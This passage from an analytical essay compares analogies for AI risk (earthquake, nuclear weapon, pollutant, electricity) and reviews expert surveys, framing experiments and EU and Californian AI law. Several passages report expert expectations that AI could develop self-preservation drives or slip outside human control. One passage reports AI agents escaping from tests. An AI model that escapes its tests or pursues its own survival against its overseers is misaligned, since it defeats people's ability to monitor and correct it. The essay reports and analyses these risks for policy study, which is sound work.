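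With those efforts, the average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. For weapons and cyberattacks it fell from 21% to 12%, and for races between developers from about 17% to 7%. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The experts evidently think policy matters a lot, though they still put every risk at 5% or more. The description was so short that each expert may have imagined different policies. Some probably thought of controls on developers and others of better-protected hospitals, so this survey can't separate a smaller hazard from lower vulnerability either.

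The LEAP experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected a restriction sooner pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected it later argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it. The dual-use comparison also recommends, roughly, regulating use rather than release.

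### Intent and accident

The LEAP panelists also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

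At $10 million per life, the 50-death threshold equals a loss of $500 million, which is 1/200 of the $100 billion threshold. A single plane crash could meet the death threshold. The 62% is therefore evidence that experts expect serious accidents or attacks, but only weak evidence that they expect a global catastrophe.

Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponization by people came in a second tier. These categories overlap, so the lower ranking of deliberate weaponization is weaker evidence against the weapon comparison than it seems. Most cyberattacks are deliberate, and a military system is a weapon even if it kills the wrong people by mistake. Because the leading causes include both accidents and attacks, a regulator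 who prepared only for accidents or only for attacks would ignore much of what the panel expects.

The Delphi experts didn't favour either explanation. They gave nearly the same probability of catastrophe to weapons and cyberattacks (21%) as to dangerous capabilities (21.5%), with wide margins of error. The first category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Dangerous capabilities can cause harm through misuse, an AI system's own goals or accidents.

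National security specialists worry more about deliberate misuse. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees. When respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation.

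That result is unsurprising, since the respondents have spent much of their careers studying adversaries and the question was about national security. A subgroup of 42, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, also answered questions about using AI in the systems that command nuclear forces. They were most afraid of accidents. The risks they chose most often, at 62% each, were false or ambiguous warnings of an attack and officers who trust the machine too much under time pressure. So even for nuclear weapons, controls on who owns them would not address what these specialists fear most.

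The Delphi experts gave governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk but gave them at most moderate responsibility. In this they largely disagreed with people who compare AI to electricity, who usually hold users responsible for misuse. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

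Saeri and colleagues point out that the same division exists in aviation, medicines, nuclear power and pollution, so it doesn't favour any one of the stricter comparisons. The division also doesn't settle who should pay damages, because their definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. An expert could give a developer a high score because it can fix a problem, without thinking that it should be liable.

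### Sudden and gradual harm

Experts disagree about whether to worry more about sudden disasters or slow decline. When the Delphi experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks and 24% included the concentration of power. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 22%. No risk came close to a majority, and three of these five resemble pollution more than an explosion.

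Gradual harms also remained serious when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take sensible measures. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Two were weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the other three were gradual harms: environmental harm (12%), inequality (11%) and the concentration of power (11%). One expert argued that power is hard to spread because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, a problem that technical safeguards inside a model would do little to solve.

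This is probably the strongest support for the pollutant comparison in any of the surveys, and the method may understate it. The researchers acknowledge that people can picture a million deaths from a weapon more easily than a threshold for slow social damage. LEAP's question about an AI-driven event has a similar bias, since a twenty-year decline is hard to count as an event.

Other LEAP questions do cover slower changes. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The experts also expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. By these forecasts, rapid progress makes fraud about one and a half times as costly as slow progress does, but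 makes a global catastrophe five times as likely. Slowing AI down would do comparatively little about fraud, which the experts expect to more than double anyway, so banks and their customers will need better defences in either case.

Among the national security specialists, 39% named the gradual handover of decisions to AI as one of their top three threats, and the same share named security flaws in AI systems. Some described how oversight could erode as people lose skills and nobody keeps track of what AI has taken over. Monitoring could help if the handover is slow enough to notice. But the specialists were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level ability in every field, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Several added that even if someone recognised a warning, no procedure exists for acting on it.

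### AI on a scale of past technologies

The dual-use comparison implies that AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet. LEAP tested this in its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. A level 7 technology is the most important of its decade, like credit cards. A level 8 technology is the most important of its century, like electricity, and a level 9 technology is the most important of its millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans.

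The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' average probabilities for where AI will be by 2040:

| Level | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards | about 30% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% |

The electricity comparison does fairly well, since electricity's level is the single most likely one. But levels 9 and 10 add up to another 35%, so on these figures AI is as likely to exceed electricity's level as to match it. The 11% for the highest level also matters because that level corresponds to newly dominant species, the reference class for which Freitas-Groff found the highest average risk of extinction.

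The Institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Most people changed their answers little, and 11% lowered them by more than a level. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

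The experts may need to revise their forecasts further. The same survey wave asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

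However, the scale measures how much a technology changes society, not how dangerous it is or whether anyone can control it. An expert could choose level 8 because they expect AI to be as useful as electricity, or because they expect it to do enormous damage. To conclude that governments should regulate AI like electricity, one also has to assume that AI's dangers come from the same sources as electricity's.

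### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to asking about comparisons. Field asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first tended to think of AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, believed people could switch off a badly behaved system, and thought others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second thought of advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a tool. They expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and were more worried about catastrophe.

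The tool cluster fits the dual-use comparison well. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI may demand strict controls and still see it as a tool. The agent cluster doesn't fit any of the four comparisons, because earthquakes, bombs, exhaust fumes and power grids don't have goals. On this evidence, one of the main disagreements among experts is whether AI will act for itself, a question the four comparisons leave out.

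The clusters are patterns of correlation, though, not two separate camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Opinion was also divided on the statements about tools and agents. About 37% thought future AI will be a tool without its own goals, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge.

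Field suggests that sceptics may not know the research on AI safety. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Another term, "instrumental convergence", refers to the idea that AI systems with different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But familiarity with this term had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

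The national security specialists' preferences suggest a way to connect the two views. Asked which kind of AI the country should prioritise, 28% chose general-purpose systems with little autonomy and another 28% chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose. Only 10% chose systems that are both general and highly autonomous. Many of them seem comfortable with AI as a general tool or a specialised agent, but not as a general agent. In open comments, some rejected the word "tool", arguing that AI is a strategic environment that changes how quickly countries must decide and how conflicts escalate, whether or not a government buys it.

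### How experts and the public weigh risk against benefit

A comparison with weapons directs attention to the danger, while a comparison with electricity makes the benefits hard to ignore. Experts and the public may find different comparisons persuasive if they weigh the two differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate short scenarios, such as AI driving cars or deciding legal cases. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. These are the averages, on a scale from −100 to +100:

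| | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 19.3 | 15.3 | −4.0 |
| Public | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |

The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicts a person's overall rating from the other two. On the same scale, the formulas are

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit.

Experts and the public both give benefit more weight than risk, by a ratio of about 3.2 for experts and 1.9 for the public. If a technology becomes 10 points riskier, experts need about 3 extra points of benefit to judge it as favourably as before, while the public needs about 5.

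The lighter weight experts give to risk explains less of their disagreement with the public than it seems to. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives a value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave, because the formula's lower starting point offsets the lighter weight on risk. The two groups reach different verdicts mainly because they disagree about how risky and how useful AI is, so better evidence on those points might bring them closer together than arguments about how much caution is appropriate.

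The public and the experts disagree most about dramatic outcomes. The public thought it more likely than not that people will lose control of AI within ten years, with an average of +18, while the experts' average was −24. Both groups thought it likely that AI will divide society, at +42 and +44, and that it will destroy many jobs. A politician who wants experts and voters to agree would therefore do better to talk about gradual harms.

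Brauner and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that experts and the public often agree about hurricanes, especially in places at high risk, but disagree about nuclear waste and nanotechnology. Experts and the public also disagree about AI, so in this respect opinion about AI is more like opinion about a controversial technology than about a storm.

In LEAP, 42% of the public panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But the public gave a much lower probability than the experts did to an event that kills 50 people. People can dislike where a technology is heading without expecting a particular disaster, and those who rate it "high risk" may be expressing that dislike more than making a forecast.

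Estimates of benefit matter for precaution because delaying AI also delays its benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey wave, in which forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy. The most dangerous scenario is also the one with the most to gain, and anyone who compares AI to a weapon and counts only the danger leaves out those gains.

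### Who answered, and what the questions were

None of these surveys used a random sample of experts, and it isn't clear what the full population would be.

| Survey | Who answered | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk, 79% of them from Europe or North America | Experts rated only risks in their own field, which they may find especially worrying |
| Field | 111 people, about 10% of those invited | Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, which also funded the survey |
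| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 of 350 people invited through professional networks | All based in the US; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work |
| Brauner and colleagues | 119 academics, 77 of them in Germany, and a German public panel | Contacts and acquaintances of the researchers |

Averages also hide much of the disagreement among experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Among the national security specialists, the median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so a regulator who planned for 33% would be using a number far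 from many of the specialists' own estimates.

Results from different surveys can also be hard to reconcile. The LEAP medians imply about a 16% chance of a harmful event by 2031. Experts in the Delphi study gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, so the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks must be at least that high. The Delphi estimate is higher even though its threshold was a million deaths, compared with 50 for LEAP. This is partly because the Delphi study also counted severe damage to rights and democracy, and because it reported means while LEAP reported medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. The choice of experts probably matters too. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

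Small wording differences can change what an answer means. In an early LEAP question, panelists had to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to call progress rapid isn't necessarily giving a 30% chance that it will be rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the write-up had confused the two, and the Institute corrected it.

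The national security survey also has a result that is easy to misread as support for the weapon comparison. It found that 61% of respondents want the US to pursue arms control agreements and 10% are opposed, but the question was about "AI-enabled weapons systems". A person can support a treaty on armed drones and still think that a chatbot has more in common with electricity. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what would reduce catastrophic risks from AI in general, respondents had the most confidence in testing models and the least in international coordination, which nuclear safeguards depend on.

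## Whether the comparison changes the rules people support

A survey can show which comparison fits a person's beliefs about AI, but not whether hearing the comparison changed those beliefs. Someone who already wants inspectors in data centres has a good reason to call AI a weapon. To measure a comparison's effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to hear different comparisons and then check whether the groups support different rules.

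Comparing AI to a nuclear weapon might change people's views in three ways. It might make them more worried about AI, persuade them that the government should regulate it, or lead them to prefer one kind of regulation, such as inspections, over another, such as a tax. Comparisons to a weapon and to a pollutant might worry people equally and still leave them wanting different rules, so evidence about worry can't settle whether the choice of comparison changes the rules people support.

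### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiment on whether a comparison changes the rules people support is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people what a city should do about an actual wild beast or virus. They suggested catching the beast and caging or killing it, and finding the source of the virus and stopping its spread. The researchers then gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions.

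Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. When the researchers asked the students which part of the text had influenced them most, only 3% picked the metaphor, and most pointed to the statistics.

In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the researchers changed only one word and still found a gap, with 71% of one group favoring enforcement and 54% of the other. Some participants had asked for more police because they thought officers deter crime or set an example to the young. When the researchers counted such answers as reform, the figures fell to 59% and 37%, so most of the first group favored enforcement while most of the second favored reform.

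The metaphor seems to work by changing how people read the facts that follow. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand did not change what people proposed. In another version, people chose what to investigate about the city. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 40% chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read the virus metaphor. The gap disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. By this logic, Krishnan's title, which called Mythos a nuclear bomb, should affect readers more than the Y2K comparison at the end of the SANS briefing.

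In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) reported four experiments that didn't reproduce the effect. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem", and scored each person from 0, for choosing two reform policies, to 2, for choosing two enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime did make people favour enforcement more. In the second experiment the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, but the choice of word made no significant difference.

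This doesn't rule out a small effect. The largest experiment had about 340 people per word. If people had simply chosen between enforcement and reform, an experiment with groups of that size would detect a true difference of five percentage points only about a quarter of the time.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of the five policies had changed its meaning. Both they and Steen and colleagues had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, but by 2014 Americans saw them as closer to social reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from that largest experiment with a new one of their own and reclassified neighbourhood watches as reform. With that change, 34.0% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus". Under the old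 classification, the same data showed the opposite effect, so the result depends heavily on how one answer is classified.

To avoid this problem, they ran another experiment with only two options, police patrols and education reform. Among participants who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". If the 521 participants were split evenly, the margin of error on that gap is about 8.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. The gap between Republicans (70.7%) and Democrats (48.8%) was nearly three times as large, although the 2011 paper had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party.

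*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 results on political metaphors, from studies with 34,783 participants in total, and found that metaphors shift beliefs and attitudes. The effects were larger when a whole message followed the logic of a metaphor than when it only contained metaphorical words. For example, a reporter who writes only about who is ahead in the polls treats an election as a race without using the word. Serious comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually carry the metaphor through the whole message, since they extend to inspectors, treaties and scarce materials. A single word probably moves opinion by a few points at most, and a sustained argument may move it further.

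### Effects on worry about AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a hopeful and an alarming description of AI on 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for AI was the average of each person's answers about developing, funding and banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. People who read the hopeful description averaged 2.59, and those who read the alarming one averaged 2.41. A random member of the first group would be more favourable to AI than a random member of the second only about 55% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither description.

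Pictures had no clear effect on their own but seemed to strengthen a matching text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people read the hopeful sentence and saw pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when they read the alarming sentence and saw pictures of menacing film robots.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments on worry about AI, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

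Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and job losses, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur among the 4,800 people in the third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Comparing AI to a bomb therefore probably doesn't make people forget the harms that resemble pollution. However, the headlines differed in how severe and how distant the danger was, not in which familiar hazard it resembled, and the published results cover perceived risk, not support for policies.

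### Effects on support for regulation

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They showed each of 1,063 Americans fifteen random sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen messages on six themes, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

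This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether even the top-ranked message would change anyone's mind. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. A warning that AI could help someone build a weapon is also different from a claim that AI resembles one. The researchers work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation, and they openly want to mobilise the public for AI regulation.

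The result seems to conflict with a poll of 2,000 American adults in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), but the questions were different. The poll's respondents rated reasons not to build advanced AI and gave the highest ratings to extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. A person can think extinction is the best reason not to build superhuman AI and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs.

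In the same poll, about three quarters of respondents wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment", roughly the same share as the 73% who wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The comparison with medicines may not have increased support, but it is hard to tell because the phrase also names the rule, and the pollsters didn't randomly assign some respondents to see only one of the two. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, so it had an interest in finding strong support for regulation.

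A majority supports some kind of oversight even when the wording changes. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports its poll of 1,007 likely American voters. The institute described federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Some of this variation reflects differences in the policy itself, since the lowest figure was for national security testing of the most capable models.

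What people had to choose between made a much larger difference:

| Policy | Alternative offered | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on a local data centre | Data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Ban on a local data centre | Data centre with safeguards | 38% |

The first pair of questions differed slightly in wording, but a drop of 42 points is far larger than any effect researchers have found from changing a metaphor. A comparison may therefore have most of its influence earlier, when it determines which options officials think of, as Maas suggests in his review. If legislators think only of a ban or inaction, they will find strong support for a ban that most voters would reject if offered standards instead.

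The poll also presented the case against regulation unfavourably. Only 8% chose the option without rules over mandatory standards, but that option left all responsibility with users. Most people who compare AI to electricity would want rules for specific uses such as medicine and banking, so the result is weak evidence of how popular their position is.

### Effects on the kind of regulation

The best evidence on which rules people prefer comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because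 the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, and in the rest, people chose the one aimed at safety about 60% of the time. Government rules led self-regulation by firms by only about 3 points, as did international rules over national ones, and these preferences differed by country. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

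Lundgren and Tallberg also had all participants judge proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The preference for safety was much the same in all three. People preferred international rules most clearly for warfare, and had no clear preference between governments and firms in the workplace. This suggests that the setting affects who people want to write the rules more than what they want the rules to achieve. But this is only indirect evidence about the effect of comparing AI to a weapon, because AI that soldiers use in battle is literally part of one.

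People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, so a frightening comparison might change which rules people support by making them more afraid. But the researchers didn't assign these perceptions, and generally cautious people may both fear AI and prefer safety. Even if fear does increase the preference for safety, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved perceived risk by only about a quarter of a point, which would probably have little effect on policy preferences.

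### The comparisons people already have

New comparisons also have to compete with what people already believe about AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including "tool", "brain", "thief" and "god". Over that period, the metaphors came to portray AI as warmer and more human. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted it.

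People's attitudes toward AI may determine which metaphor they choose, rather than the reverse. For example, an illustrator may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. The researchers also didn't ask about regulation. They asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so we can't tell from the answers how many people would compare its dangers to those of a bomb or a power grid.

### An experiment on the four comparisons

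No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read that AI is like a natural hazard, a weapon, a pollutant or a dual-use platform. One could do so with a single set of facts, such as a model that finds security flaws on its own. A fifth group would read the facts without any comparison. The researchers could adopt the format of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answer questions, read a briefing packet and then answer again. They would measure worry, support for regulation and choice of rules separately, using a conjoint experiment for the last. If comparisons bring their own rules, the groups should differ roughly as follows:

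| AI is like | Preferred precaution | Who should pay | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake | Emergency plans and stronger defences | Insurers and the state | Early signs and incidents |
| A nuclear weapon | Licences and limits on chips | Unclear, since the law treats reactors, explosives and guns differently | Data centres |
| Car exhaust | Taxes or caps | A fund that all developers pay into | Effects across society |
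| Electricity | Rules for particular uses | The user at fault | Customers and usage records |

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups when opinion is evenly split, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people,

or about 7,850 for all five. Comparing every group with every other takes ten tests, and a threshold strict enough to allow for that raises the total to about 13,300, slightly fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

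A bomb also sounds worse than car exhaust, so if the weapon group wanted stricter rules, it might be because the image is more severe and not because it resembles AI. Thibodeau and Boroditsky similarly don't consider "problem" a neutral substitute for "beast". Researchers running the experiment should first test the descriptions on other people and adjust them until they seem about equally serious. A separate group should classify the policies before the experiment starts, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch.

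A longer description that mentions inspectors might make people favour inspections simply by telling them that inspections exist. To check this, some participants should read about the rules without the comparison, and others should read the comparison without the rules. If the rules alone had the same effect as both together, the comparison would matter mainly by telling people which rules are possible. Some participants should also read two rival comparisons, as people do in a real debate.

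Legislators' staff and officials should take part as well as the public. They draft the rules and usually hear objections to a comparison before they act on it, which might make them harder to influence than a student who reads one paragraph about a beast. But they also hear the same comparison for months, often from people proposing a draft law.

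## Which comparisons the laws of 2025 and 2026 follow

Politicians often describe AI in one way and regulate it in another. President Trump, for example, now calls it "super intelligence", but the accord he signed with six AI companies in September 2026 provides for internal checks and audits much like a bank's. A law's requirements are therefore a better guide than the speeches around it to which comparison it follows. The parts of each measure to examine are its trigger, which is whatever brings a company or product under the rules, and then its precaution, liability and monitoring.

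### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly follows European product-safety law. A company that makes lifts or toys has to check them against legal requirements, put a CE mark on them and watch for faults after the sale. The Act extends this approach to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits. Their providers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents.

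The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on how AI is used, roughly as people who compare AI to electricity recommend. A recruitment tool is high-risk, but a writing aid built on the same model isn't. These rules don't apply yet. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives August 2026 as their original date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys. The same package includes a ban that takes effect sooner. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

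Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing but is equally capable. The Commission must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, as they will any fixed limit on computing.

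The EU's compute threshold looks like something from nuclear safeguards, but crossing it has much milder consequences. A provider above the threshold doesn't need permission to train or release a model. It must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, as activeMind.legal sets out. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, would ban training runs a tenth the size of the EU threshold.

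The tier covers a broader range of harms than a weapon causes. The legal definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, includes damage to fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread through the many products built on a model. That could cover the slow harms that resemble pollution. But each provider assesses only its own model, so the tier only partly addresses Smuha's complaint that the 2021 draft treated each system in isolation.

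The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists its powers, which include requesting documents, accessing models to evaluate them, ordering a provider to reduce a risk, and fining it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. These powers are closer to nuclear inspection than anything in the American measures, although the IAEA inspects on a schedule and the AI Office does not.

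By 6 December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about AI agents that escaped from tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to these incidents. This difficulty arises because the Act follows the product-safety model, in which most duties begin when a company puts something on the market. That timing is reasonable for toys, which can't hurt the public before they leave the factory, but a nuclear operator needs a licence before it first starts a reactor.

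### Who pays for harm in the EU

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them sue. It would have kept negligence as the standard, but if a victim proved negligence that had probably influenced what the AI did, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Industry groups lobbied against the proposal. In February 2025 the Commission said that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year.

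The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, survived. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question in Europe that American courts are still deciding case by case. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defects, with no cap on the total. If hackers exploit a security flaw in a product, their part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, whereas American law largely protects gun makers from liability when someone uses a gun to commit a crime.

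A claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. When technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, but only if the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help someone injured by a faulty medical AI. It wouldn't help the scam victims in the earlier example, because the chance that AI caused any one victim's loss was only 23%.

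The directive is also limited to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses, discrimination and damage to public trust, and only individuals can claim. If a defective AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient who is injured as a result may have a claim, but the hospital can't use the directive to recover its lost income. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. That may be a large exception for AI, because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

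### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a higher threshold than the AI Act's. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach the European threshold in about 23 days and the Californian one in about 231 days.

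A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it secures its model weights. The developer can mostly choose what the framework says, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks the promises it publishes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes nearly everything that resembles pollution.

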